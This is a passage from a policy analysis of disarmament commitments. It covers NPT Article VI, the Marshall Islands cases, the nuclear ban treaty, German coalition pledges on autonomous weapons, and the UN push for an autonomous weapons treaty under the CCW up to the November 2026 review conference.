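The Marshall Islands, a Pacific country where the United States carried out 67 nuclear tests between 1946 and 1958, tried to enforce that duty in April 2014. It filed cases at the Court against all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance, so only those three cases went ahead. Since India and Pakistan were outside the NPT, the Marshall Islands argued that the duty to negotiate had become customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

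In October 2016 the Court dismissed all three cases without deciding whether anyone had broken the duty. The Court held that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed, because its earlier public statements had been too general for the three governments to know that it was accusing them specifically. The vote was 9 to 7 in the Indian and Pakistani cases and 8 to 8 in the British case, which the president's casting vote decided. A separate lawsuit against the United States also failed in American courts.

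Article VI provided a basis for holding governments to account here, since three of them had to respond to a legal claim. But those three could win on procedure, and six others did not have to respond at the international court.

### How frustration led to a ban

Campaigners achieved more outside the courts. Many had wanted the 2010 conference to start work on a convention to abolish nuclear weapons. *Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2017), by the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP, records their disappointment that the final text mentioned such a convention only twice and did not endorse it. In IPS's *U.N. Nuke Meet Ends with Good Intentions and Empty Promises* (2010), Rebecca Johnson of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons said that reaffirming unfulfilled commitments from ten or fifteen years earlier was not enough.

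The 2010 text did, however, express deep concern about the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of any use of nuclear weapons. Norway, Mexico and Austria built on that phrase by hosting conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what a nuclear explosion would do to people and how little relief agencies could do afterwards. At the last conference, Austria pledged to work towards closing the legal gap that left nuclear weapons without a general ban, and more than 120 states eventually endorsed the pledge. Supporters took the idea of a ban to the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. Some opponents of autonomous weapons favour the same change of forum.

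In December 2016 the Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to open negotiations. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. The treaty, which took effect in January 2021, forbids its members to develop, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons.

More than 70 states had become parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) by late 2025. Perera (2026), in *TPNW First Review Conference 2026*, a commentator's account of the members' meeting at the end of 2026, counted 101 supporting states, which presumably includes some that have signed but not ratified. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations or has joined the treaty. Nearly all of their allies also stayed away, including Germany, where governing parties had made their own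 nuclear promises.

### Three failed conferences in a row

The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty have not agreed on the substance of a final document since 2010. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) reported the immediate causes in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russian forces were occupying. In 2026 the United States insisted on a statement that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons, and Iran refused. Iran also complained that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

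None of these three disputes was directly about Article VI, which weakens the claim that broken disarmament promises caused the failures. Goodman (2026) concluded in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that such conferences should not focus on regional issues. But Wan (2026) argued in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* that blaming the Iran dispute hid the weakness of the draft.

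The drafting history supports Wan. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the first draft included the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. The final version no longer included that principle, criticism of states that were expanding their arsenals, or a call for a successor to New START. Flatoff and Kimball reported that the five worked together to remove specific commitments, even though they disagreed about whether and how to act on Article VI. Other states did save a passage urging the nuclear powers to ratify the test ban.

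By the last day, few delegations had much reason to fight for the text. Elbahtimy, who followed the final hours in New York, describes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026) widespread indifference to the draft, even among the treaty's traditional supporters. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, could have put the draft to the meeting and made the objectors block it openly. He decided against it because he saw that there was no consensus and wanted to remain neutral, and his decision spared everyone the blame. He nonetheless called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

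The conference met less than three months after the expiry of New START, which had capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) noted that the expiry left the two largest arsenals without agreed limits for the first time in over fifty years. At the conference, Russia and China urged the United States to consider Moscow's offer to respect the old limits for another year. The United States said it had proposed talks that would include the other nuclear-weapon states. China had "no interest" in such talks, which it saw as an American attempt to shift responsibility.

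Each government can therefore point to its own offer and accuse another of bad faith. But Chatham House also reported that the five had removed a call for them to begin disarmament negotiations, which is hard to reconcile even with the narrow reading of Article VI.

### A new treaty and a weaker old one

The unkept promise seems to have helped produce the 2017 ban. The ban's preamble repeats the Court's 1996 wording on pursuing negotiations and bringing them to a conclusion, and it expresses concern at the slow pace of disarmament. Such references are evidence of an agenda effect.

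Article VI may not have been essential to the new treaty, however. Coalitions of governments and campaigners had already won bans on anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 by similar methods, without a decades-old promise to cite. The treaty has not removed any warheads, because no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Its supporters hope it will gradually make the weapons less acceptable, but that would be hard to measure.

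The evidence that the promise weakened the NPT is more mixed. *A Broken Bargain?* (2026), by the British security think tank BASIC, argues that states increasingly treat the treaty's obligations as separate rather than as parts of one exchange. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear states in May 2026 that it was wrong to assume others would keep their side of the bargain regardless.

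Some states have held back from further non-proliferation commitments. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out further restrictions under the NPT until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament, and Brazil has not accepted the additional protocol, the agency's stricter inspection agreement. In 2007 Ford complained that governments were using Article VI to excuse their own breaches. At the close of the 2026 conference, Iran's representative, under pressure over inspections, accused the United States, Britain and France of a "manifest violation" of their obligations for keeping their arsenals. Both sincere campaigners and governments whose own compliance is in doubt can therefore invoke Article VI.

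Most states have not responded as Brazil did. By 2010, 102 of them were applying additional protocols. Up to the 2026 conference, North Korea was the only state that had announced its withdrawal from the treaty, and it blamed American hostility. NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, credits the treaty and the system around it with helping to prevent a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. But many countries also stayed out of the arms race because an ally protected them or because a bomb would have been expensive and dangerous to build. Those reasons do not depend on Article VI, which may be why the treaty has kept its members while becoming harder to strengthen.

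## Germany's coalition treaties and the ban on autonomous weapons

A promise in a German coalition treaty lasts only until the next election, when the parties of a new government negotiate a new text. This makes it easier to drop than Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which no single government can delete. Three consecutive coalition treaties, in 2013, 2018 and 2021, promised to outlaw autonomous weapons in some form. The foreign and defence chapter of the 2025 treaty does not mention them.

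The Social Democrats (SPD) signed all four coalition treaties. Their partners were the conservative CDU and its Bavarian sister party, the CSU, in 2013, 2018 and 2025, and the Greens and the liberal FDP in 2021.

| Year | Parties | Weapons covered | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | CDU, CSU, SPD | "Fully automated" systems that take the decision to use weapons away from people | To work for their "outlawing under international law" |
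| 2018 | CDU, CSU, SPD | Autonomous systems "removed from human control" | "We want to outlaw them worldwide" |
| 2021 | SPD, Greens, FDP | Lethal autonomous systems "completely removed from human control" | To "actively" advance their international outlawing |
| 2025 | CDU, CSU, SPD | None named | Arms control, non-proliferation and disarmament as a "long-term goal" |

The first three promises use the German word *Ächtung*, or its verb, which can mean a legal prohibition or a general condemnation. In 2013 the parties made clear that they meant a legal prohibition by adding "under international law", but they left those words out in 2018 and 2021. English versions of the 2021 promise therefore differ. *New German "Traffic Light Coalition" Ambivalent About Legally Binding Action* (Küchenmeister, Brakel and Pletsch, 2021), a statement by campaigners for a ban, translates the word as "rejection".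 *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Hoffberger-Pippan, Vohs and Köhler, 2022), a paper from the SWP, a Berlin institute that advises the government on foreign policy, uses "outlawing".

The promises also differ in whether Germany can keep them alone. In 2013 and 2021 the parties promised to work for a ban, which any German government can do. In 2018 the parties wrote "we want to outlaw them worldwide", which depends on more than a hundred other states.

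The 2025 treaty between the CDU, CSU and SPD, *Verantwortung für Deutschland*, is much harder to break. The parties wrote that their long-term goal "remains the commitment" to arms control, and it is hard to imagine what would break such a commitment. A few pages later they promised to develop artificial intelligence and unmanned systems, "also combat-capable" ones, and to bring them into the armed forces.

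Since the same three parties had promised a ban in 2013 and 2018, a change of partners cannot explain why the promise is missing from the 2025 treaty. The war in Ukraine probably explains much of the change. The treaty's foreign policy chapter opens with the claim that German security is under greater threat than at any time since the Cold War. The SPD was also in a weaker negotiating position, having won about 16 per cent of the vote in 2025, down from nearly 26 per cent in 2013.

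### The softening of 2021

The weaker wording of 2021 is more surprising, because two of the three parties had just campaigned for something stronger. Kevin Kühnert, a deputy leader of the SPD, had pledged to support a ban binding under international law, and the Green MP Katja Keul had made the same pledge. In their manifesto, the Greens promised to regulate autonomy in weapons "in an internationally binding manner" and to ban uses that violated ethical principles or international law. After the election, the SPD supplied the chancellor and the Greens supplied the foreign minister.

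The coalition treaty that the SPD and Greens signed with the FDP contained neither "legally binding" nor "meaningful human control", the phrase that many states and campaigners use for the standard a weapon should meet. The negotiators did not use a sentence that Küchenmeister and colleagues had offered them. It called for a binding ban, at home and abroad, on weapons that behave unpredictably and can select and attack people, and for binding rules on other weapons that choose targets without human control.

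The word "completely", which weakens the treaty's wording, predates the coalition with the FDP, so a bargain with that party does not explain its origin. The government had used it in July 2018, in a reply to written questions from Keul and other Green MPs. That reply, the Bundesregierung's *Regulierung von Autonomen Waffensystemen* (2018), opens with a notice that every answer concerns only conceivable future weapons "completely" removed from human power over life and death. The 2018 coalition treaty did not contain the word. The Foreign Office, which drafted the reply, had added it to its reading of the treaty.

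By 2021, the word "completely" had been part of the ministry's position for at least three years. The negotiators may have adopted wording that officials recommended. If so, the parties matched their promise to what German diplomats were already prepared to defend, and the civil service did as much as the FDP to defeat the campaign pledges. The drafts would settle the question, but the parties negotiated in private.

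### Why "completely" leaves so little to ban

People design every weapon and decide to buy it, load it and switch it on. On a strict reading, a weapon "completely removed from human control" would have to be outside the control of all these people, and no army has an obvious reason to want one.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines autonomous weapons only by whether people intervene after activation. Fersen (2026) points out in *Genfer Killerroboter-Konferenz* that, by this standard, armies have used autonomous weapons for years, including air and missile defences and tank systems that shoot down incoming projectiles. Many of these follow simple fixed rules and use no AI.

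In 2018 the German government classified the same weapons differently from the Red Cross. It did not count systems with autonomous "sub-functions", such as those for clearing mines or protecting troops, as autonomous weapons. It told the Greens that the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, had no autonomous or even partly autonomous weapons, only remote-controlled ones and "automated" ones, which follow programmed instructions. Under these definitions, a missile defence battery in automatic mode is autonomous to the Red Cross but automated to the German government.

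In 2021 France proposed a definition, which Germany supported, that distinguishes between fully and partially autonomous weapons. According to Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, a *fully* autonomous weapon can select its target and start an attack without human intervention, and can also change its own strategic mission. A *partially* autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets within a framework that human operators have set. France and Germany wanted to prohibit fully autonomous weapons and regulate partially autonomous ones.

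Suppose an operator orders a drone to destroy any tank it finds within a marked area of ten square kilometres during the next hour. The operator never sees the tank the drone picks, and nobody confirms the attack. The drone is an autonomous weapon under the Red Cross definition, but only partially autonomous under the Franco-German one, because a person chose the area, the hour and the type of target. The ban would cover the drone only if it could decide by itself to fight a different battle.

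Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues doubted China's sincerity because it wanted to count weapons as autonomous only if they can modify or expand their own mission. Germany wants to prohibit a category that is nearly as narrow, but it also asks for rules on weapons outside that category, so the value of its proposal depends almost entirely on how strict those rules are. Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues also objected to the word "lethal", since weapons that are not meant to kill can still cause great suffering and the line between lethal and non-lethal weapons is hard to draw.

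A ban on weapons that nobody has built may still be worthwhile. In their 2018 questions, the Greens cited as the model the preventive ban on blinding laser weapons, which states agreed in the 1990s. But that ban was possible because it covered the weapon that worried people. A ban limited to "completely" autonomous weapons would leave out the drones that worry people now.

### What Germany did at the talks

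The German government worked to keep this promise. When the Greens asked what it had done since 2013, it cited an informal working group under the weapons convention. States set up the group in 2014, largely on German initiative, and Germany chaired it in 2015 and 2016. In 2016 the member states turned it into a formal group of government experts. Germany and France held workshops for diplomats and campaigners, and Germany funded iPRAW, an international panel of researchers, to advise the negotiators. Few voters follow the subject, so the staff time spent on it suggests that the government wanted more than public approval.

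Germany worked for much less than a ban, though. In November 2017 it and France proposed a non-binding political declaration in which states would affirm the principle of effective human control over all future lethal autonomous weapons. They planned to follow it with transparency measures, a military code of conduct, and a committee of scientists to keep governments informed about the technology. When the Greens asked whether the German government would push for a mandate to negotiate a prohibition, it referred them to an answer about extending the experts' discussions.

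It also declined to legislate at home. It replied that Germany was already bound by humanitarian law and arms control agreements, so it planned no additional national steps to carry out the coalition treaty. But obeying existing law does not amount to outlawing lethal autonomous weapons if that law permits them in principle. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), which the Bundestag's research staff wrote at an MP's request, starts from the view that these weapons do not violate international law as such.

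The Bundestag, the national parliament, did not advance the promise either. Coalition treaties normally require the governing parties to vote together and not form majorities with opposition parties, and the governing parties voted down opposition motions for a ban. SPD members who favoured a ban therefore had to vote against one, so these votes are poor evidence of what they wanted. The votes better show how a coalition treaty works, because the duty to vote together is more precise than the duty to seek a ban was.

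By 2022 Germany still had no national position on autonomous weapons, while France and the United States did. Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues suggested that this was because the foreign and defence ministries disagreed and Germany tended to wait for important allies. They wanted a document that set out what human control requires. In their view, an operator must understand the situation and be able to intervene during the attack, and both the weapon's design and the way soldiers use it must make this possible. The rules could be stricter for weapons used in a city than for an autonomous submarine. The gap has since narrowed, as the defence ministry now has its own guidelines, which the research staff's paper discusses alongside criteria such as predictability and the ability to intervene.

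Meanwhile Germany's position abroad became firmer. The federal government's disarmament report, *Jahresbericht Rüstungskontrolle, Abrüstung, Nichtverbreitung 2025* (2026), described a two-tier approach, shared with France and a group of eleven states, that would ban weapons wholly outside human control and regulate others with autonomous functions. Before the Geneva conference of November 2026, the government called for a legally binding treaty on these lines. According to the Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Regeln für Killerroboter* (2026), the German delegation made clear during the conference that it would accept less to avoid blocking consensus.

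German diplomats thus did the opposite of what the coalition treaties would have led one to expect. The coalition that promised a worldwide ban in 2018 asked for a non-binding declaration, while the one that made no such promise in 2025 supported a binding treaty in Geneva. Other governments had also moved towards a treaty, which made it easier for Germany to ask for one.

### The case for a weaker text

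In 2018 the government justified the declaration by saying that an international ban did "not currently appear achievable" because the member states were too far apart. Germany would therefore develop options that could bring all of them to take some steps. The government said the joint paper could bridge hardened positions and keep the talks from stalling, and noted that it was the only concrete proposal for further work. Outlawing the weapons remained the goal, with the declaration as a first step.

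Preferring a declaration to a treaty is reasonable. A treaty without the United States, Russia, China or Israel would mostly restrain countries that were never going to lead in these weapons, just as the 2017 nuclear prohibition treaty binds only countries without nuclear weapons. A declaration that the main producers accepted might influence their training and procurement, and later negotiators could build on its terms.

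The critics reply that the steps achieved nothing. Member states did agree on eleven non-binding guiding principles in 2019, but they never issued the declaration. Rohrbach (2026), in *Maschine am Abzug*, a guest article for the German news site netzpolitik.org, argues that years of non-binding talks have not persuaded the United States, Russia, China or Israel to support a ban, and that time may be running out as the weapons spread. She says that in the last round of drafting American and Russian delegates attacked even wording that had seemed settled for years. References to ethical standards and human rights disappeared, as did the requirement that a person check targets proposed by AI.

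The outcome of the expert group's final session in September 2026 supports her claim. Fersen (2026), in *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen*, reports that the states agreed on a text with no legal force, and that the United States and Russia pressed for softer language into the night. Nicole van Rooijen, head of the international campaign Stop Killer Robots, said that the last hours had considerably diluted three years of work.

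The weak point in the government's defence is that a non-binding text needs consensus just as a treaty does. A softer demand gives objectors less to oppose, but they keep their veto and can go on objecting until very little is left. The government's best answer is that a harder line would not have worked either. The United States opposed a negotiating mandate in November, and German insistence on one would probably have produced no agreement at all. Thomas Küchenmeister, the German spokesman for Stop Killer Robots, called the mandate that emerged "soft as wax".

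Germany could have avoided the veto by passing a national law against buying or using the weapons it rejects, which would have needed only a majority in the Bundestag. If the government was as sure as it said that it would never want such weapons, it would have given up little by passing the law. Ministers could object that a German definition might restrict the Bundeswehr in joint operations with allies who had adopted a different one, but that argument does not appear in the 2018 reply.

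### Buying drones

In its treaty, the 2021 coalition promised to let the Bundeswehr arm its drones, subject to binding conditions, and to work against autonomous weapons. It kept the first promise in April 2022, when the Bundestag's budget committee released the money to arm the Heron TP, a large remotely piloted drone. The two promises did not conflict, because the drone's crew decides whether to fire.

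Newer purchases come closer to autonomous weapons. In 2025 the Bundeswehr began trials of loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area until they find a target and then destroy it by crashing into it. In February 2026 the budget committee approved the first large orders, worth more than €500 million, from two German start-ups, Helsing and Stark. Helsing says its HX-2 drone can search for and attack targets without a continuous data link, which matters when both sides jam radio signals. The company also says a human operator stays "in or on the loop" for all critical decisions.

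That assurance is hard to evaluate once the drone loses its link to the operator. If the operator has already approved a particular vehicle, a person has made the decision, but if the operator has approved only a type of vehicle in a given area, the drone chooses the target. The Bundestag research paper has a section on such "lost-link" cases and another on swarms. The 2021 wording would not forbid either drone, since a person launched it, but the 2013 wording, which depended on who decides to use the weapon, might forbid the one that chooses its own target.

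Ministers can reasonably say that these purchases break no promise. Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues held that the commitment to outlaw some weapons did not mean rejecting military technology in general, and they wanted Germany to name the benefits of autonomy, such as speed, precision and the protection of its own soldiers. Brunsson would look for one ministry talking against a weapon while another buys it, but that is only partly the case here, because the foreign ministry had defined the forbidden weapon so narrowly that the defence ministry could buy almost anything else.

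The pledge may have had some influence on how these weapons are built. Germany, France and Spain set out to develop the Future Combat Air System, in which a combat aircraft would fly with drones and some parts would have autonomous functions. An independent panel was to ensure that the project kept to the commitment against weapons outside human control. The EU's defence fund will not pay for lethal autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control over strikes on people, but the European Parliament had pressed for this, so the German promise may not have been the cause.

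### Two nuclear promises

German coalition treaties allow a comparison, within one country, between a promise that needed allies and one that did not. In 2009 the CDU, CSU and FDP promised to press, within NATO and with Washington, for the withdrawal of the last American nuclear weapons in Germany, thought to be about 20 bombs at the Büchel air base. The FDP had campaigned for the withdrawal, and its leader, Guido Westerwelle, became foreign minister. In February 2010 he and the foreign ministers of Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Norway asked NATO to discuss its nuclear policy.

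The allies discussed it but did not agree. In the strategy they adopted that November, they declared that NATO would remain a nuclear alliance as long as nuclear weapons existed, and in 2012 they made further reductions depend on steps by Russia. The bombs stayed, and in 2022 a different coalition, whose own treaty included the goal of a Germany free of nuclear weapons, decided to buy American F-35 aircraft to carry them.

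Withdrawing American nuclear weapons from Germany required allied consent partly because the coalition parties had made it a condition. Canada and Greece had both stopped hosting such weapons without leaving NATO, and Germany could have told Washington that it wished to do the same. But the CDU and CSU did not want to act alone, and a promise to raise the matter in the alliance gave the FDP a sentence in the coalition treaty while leaving the decision to governments that were likely to refuse.

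In 2021 the SPD, Greens and FDP promised that Germany would attend the conference of the members of the nuclear prohibition treaty as an observer, which it could do without its allies' permission. The promise still left Germany two grounds for staying away, since it would attend "in light of" the results of the next review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and in close consultation with its allies. Germany used neither. It sent a delegation to the members' first meeting in Vienna in June 2022, two months before the delayed review conference, and another to New York in 2023. Each time it explained that its duties in NATO prevented it from joining the treaty.

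Germany stayed away from the third meeting of states parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in March 2025, when the coalition had collapsed and a caretaker government was in office. The 2025 coalition treaty between the CDU, CSU and SPD calls Germany's part in NATO's nuclear arrangements an integral element of deterrence, and its foreign and defence chapter does not mention the prohibition treaty.

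The outcomes are what one would expect if governments keep the promises they can fulfil alone. But the second promise also demanded much less, since observing a conference takes a few diplomats a few days and removes no weapon. A fairer test would be a demanding promise that Germany could keep alone, such as a national law against autonomous weapons, but no coalition promised one.

### Who quoted the promise

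The Greens used the pledge most directly, while they were in opposition. Their 2018 questions cited the coalition treaties by year and asked what the government had done to carry them out. The government had to state that it planned no law, thought a ban unachievable for the time being, and counted only weapons completely removed from human decision as autonomous. These answers show that the narrowing of 2021 began earlier and was not a last-minute compromise. The questions had no traceable effect on policy, however. Keul, the MP whose name headed them, became a junior minister in the Foreign Office in December 2021, in a government that kept the narrow definition.

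Within days of the 2021 treaty's publication, Küchenmeister and colleagues could show which of the campaign's words were missing from it. Their text had no more effect on the coalition than the sentence they had drafted for it, but it gave journalists a comparison anyone could check.

In 2018 the government named its support for iPRAW as one of the ways it was fulfilling the coalition treaty. Four years later the SWP researchers who ran the panel, with money from the Foreign Office, compared the government's commitment to a labour of Sisyphus. They told it to adopt a national position, which they wrote would show that Germany "can be counted on to keep its political promises". The government had therefore funded some critics of its pledge as part of its effort to fulfil it. This is a modest agenda effect, and one of the few in this case that can be traced through funding.

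Dropping the promise in 2025 seems to have done the coalition very little harm. Nearly 85 per cent of the SPD members who voted on the new treaty approved it. They were voting on 140-odd pages about pensions, taxes, migration and much else, so the result shows only that too few of them minded losing the sentence on autonomous weapons to endanger the rest. The continuity of German diplomacy must also have softened any criticism. On the opening day of the Geneva conference in November 2026, Rohrbach could still write that Germany had supported the aim of binding rules since the beginning of the debate.

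The loss of the pledge may make it harder to hold the government to account at home. *Stegner fordert klarere Regeln für KI-Waffen* (2026) reports that Ralf Stegner, a member of parliament for the SPD, which is in the government, called in December 2026 for clearer rules on the Bundeswehr's use of autonomous weapons, in response to the defence ministry's AI plans. In 2013, 2018 or 2021 he could have quoted the coalition treaty's pledge to seek a ban on such weapons to ministers. The defence chapter of the 2025 treaty instead promises to promote combat-capable unmanned systems.

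## The United Nations target of an autonomous weapons treaty by 2026

German coalitions promised to work for a ban on autonomous weapons without setting a date. In July 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. Governments then did nearly all the work towards it under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any one of them could block a treaty.

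### How the convention works

States adopted the convention in 1980 to prohibit or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes it as a framework. The detailed rules are in five protocols, each on one kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers. The newest, on explosives left behind after wars, dates from 2003. A protocol on autonomous weapons would be the sixth.

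According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, members first asked for expert talks on the subject in 2013. Those talks led to a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which can only make recommendations. The members make the decisions at annual meetings and at a larger review conference every five years. They could have opened treaty negotiations at the 2021 review conference, but Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate 'killer robots'* (2021) reported that they agreed only to keep talking.

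Consensus under the convention means that no member formally objects, so a government that dislikes a text can let it pass by staying silent. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, notes that many other international bodies can settle at least procedural disputes by majority vote. He quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus under the convention has gradually turned from an aspiration into a requirement.

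Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of members can call a conference to consider a new protocol, and Panama suggested exploring that route in September 2026. But the conference would have to adopt the protocol the same way as the convention itself, which states adopted without a vote.

The veto covers procedure as well as substance. Reaching Critical Will, a programme that reports on disarmament meetings, reported that Russia's demands about when non-governmental organisations could speak took up almost the whole first day of the 2024 annual meeting, as a similar dispute had the year before. In 2025, it reported, delegates skipped the general debate and the meeting lasted 31 minutes.

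### The arithmetic of consensus

If each of the 128 members is 99 per cent likely to accept a text, and each decides independently, the chance of consensus is about 28 per cent, as calculated earlier. If two of them are instead only 10 per cent likely to accept it, the chance falls to about 0.3 per cent. Even if the other 126 were certain to agree, it would be only 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1).

Governments do not decide independently. The two reluctant members may influence each other, since objecting alone is more embarrassing than objecting together. If each would accept whenever the other did, the chance that both accept would rise from 1 per cent to 10 per cent. Willing governments also tend to move together. If the other 126 acted as 20 blocs, each 99 per cent likely to agree, the chance that all of them agreed would be about 82 per cent. Assuming independence therefore tends to understate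 the chance of consensus, but even with correlation, that chance cannot exceed the chance that the most reluctant member accepts.

The calculation also treats the text as fixed, but negotiators can keep weakening it until nobody objects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 members would accept a text with a strictness of up to 80 out of 100, 26 would accept up to 50, and two would accept no more than 10. Consensus would produce a text at 10, while a two-thirds vote could produce one at 80. If campaigners then persuaded 20 of the 26 moderate members to accept 80, the consensus text would stay at 10 unless the last two governments also agreed to something stricter.

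### Where the date came from

Guterres set the target in *A New Agenda for Peace*, a July 2023 policy paper. He wanted states to prohibit autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with the laws of war, and to regulate all others. That October, he and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), jointly appealed to states to open negotiations and finish them by 2026. Neither text required states to negotiate within the convention.

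The UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, took up the subject the same autumn. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member state, votes on draft resolutions before the full Assembly does.

| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report by the Secretary-General on governments' views |
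| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Informal consultations in New York in 2025 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the expert group's draft elements, with a view to negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations on an instrument under the convention |

The full Assembly adopted the first three resolutions by 152 votes to 4, 166 to 3, and 164 to 6. The Assembly did not set 2026 as its own deadline, and in 2026 the committee still asked the convention's members to do the negotiating. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists that year's five opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. The United States had voted for the 2023 resolution.

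The next review conference and the end of Guterres's term both fell at the end of 2026, which partly explains the choice of year. The pace of the technology was another reason. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the ICRC warns that armies are already using such weapons and that the people who launch them will probably not know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where. A deadline can also make a ministry take a decision it would otherwise postpone. Campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions had seen two such deadlines met.

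Under the earlier decision model, the target also carried little risk for Guterres, because governments would cast the vetoes and he would leave office on the day the deadline passed. But he had no voters to impress, and he and Spoljaric renewed their appeal in August 2026, when there was clearly not going to be a treaty that year. He seems more likely to have been asking for too much on purpose, or to have really hoped for a treaty, than to have been trying to please an audience.

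Four months after Guterres set the date, the convention's members gave the expert group a new mandate. The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing to other governments, describes the mandate's wording as carefully crafted. The group was to report to the review conference at the end of 2026, in line with Guterres's target, but it was to formulate only "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The members had not agreed that the result should be a treaty, or even that it should be binding.

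### Three years of drafting

From 2024 the group met for ten days a year under a Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, who compiled a draft that delegates revised session by session. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) opens with the condition that no part had consensus until the whole text did. This lets delegates offer concessions without being bound by them if the final deal is bad, but it also lets a government reopen any paragraph on the last day.

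*Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by Automated Decision Research, a monitoring project linked to the campaign for a treaty, counts the governments willing to negotiate from this draft. In September 2025, 42 states made a joint statement in favour. By the end of the group's last session, in September 2026, the total was 76, including 70 members of the convention, a majority of its membership.

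At that session the group adopted its report by consensus, but only after the late cuts that the German critics described. Belgium had warned beforehand against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree", according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation.

The remaining text is still broad. At a September meeting to prepare the review conference, Robert in den Bosch said it included a description of a lethal autonomous weapon, a requirement of control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk over the life of a weapon, and provisions on responsibility. An American delegate said that agreement on a description had "long eluded" the group. Austria welcomed the common ground but said that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

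### The arguments of the two sides

The automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records governments' reasons in their own words, before anyone had to compromise.

Russia argued that existing law is enough, that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control over its own systems. It called the convention the best platform and warned that discussion elsewhere would be counterproductive. Because Russia can veto any outcome under the convention, it has a clear interest in keeping the talks there, though this does not make its legal argument wrong.

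The American delegate was more encouraging about further work. The United States wanted a mandate of several years, more meeting days, and specialist subgroups on legal and technical questions. It also proposed that governments voluntarily share information on how they apply the laws of war to these weapons. It said the experts still needed time to work out how existing rules apply and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. On this view, a treaty written now might cover too much or too little.

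The majority accepts that existing law applies but doubts that it is specific enough. Austria feared that without common rules each country would develop its own interpretation. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reported that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can adequately understand, predict or control. The American position partly supports the majority, because if experts need several more years to establish how the existing rules apply, a commander in the field can hardly be sure today. But this is an argument for clearer rules, which the United States thinks guidelines can supply.

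Many governments took positions between the two camps. France could accept a negotiating mandate but would work towards any text that could win consensus. India did not want to stigmatise a new technology and noted that countries face different threats. China asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone. Switzerland wanted a binding treaty but was open to combining it with non-binding parts, an approach close to the one the conference discussed two months later.

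### The conference of November 2026

Two proposals were ready before the conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol the same year. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on the subject, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end.

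Russia first contested the procedure. In the week before the review conference, it refused to let two annual meetings on existing protocols adopt their agendas unless observers spoke only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". It mainly objected to the European Union, which attends as an observer and had often used its time to condemn the war in Ukraine. Ireland said the conditions would give Russia a veto over what observers say, and the United States also objected. Both meetings ended without adopting an agenda. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that the same dispute disrupted the review conference when it opened on Monday 16 November.

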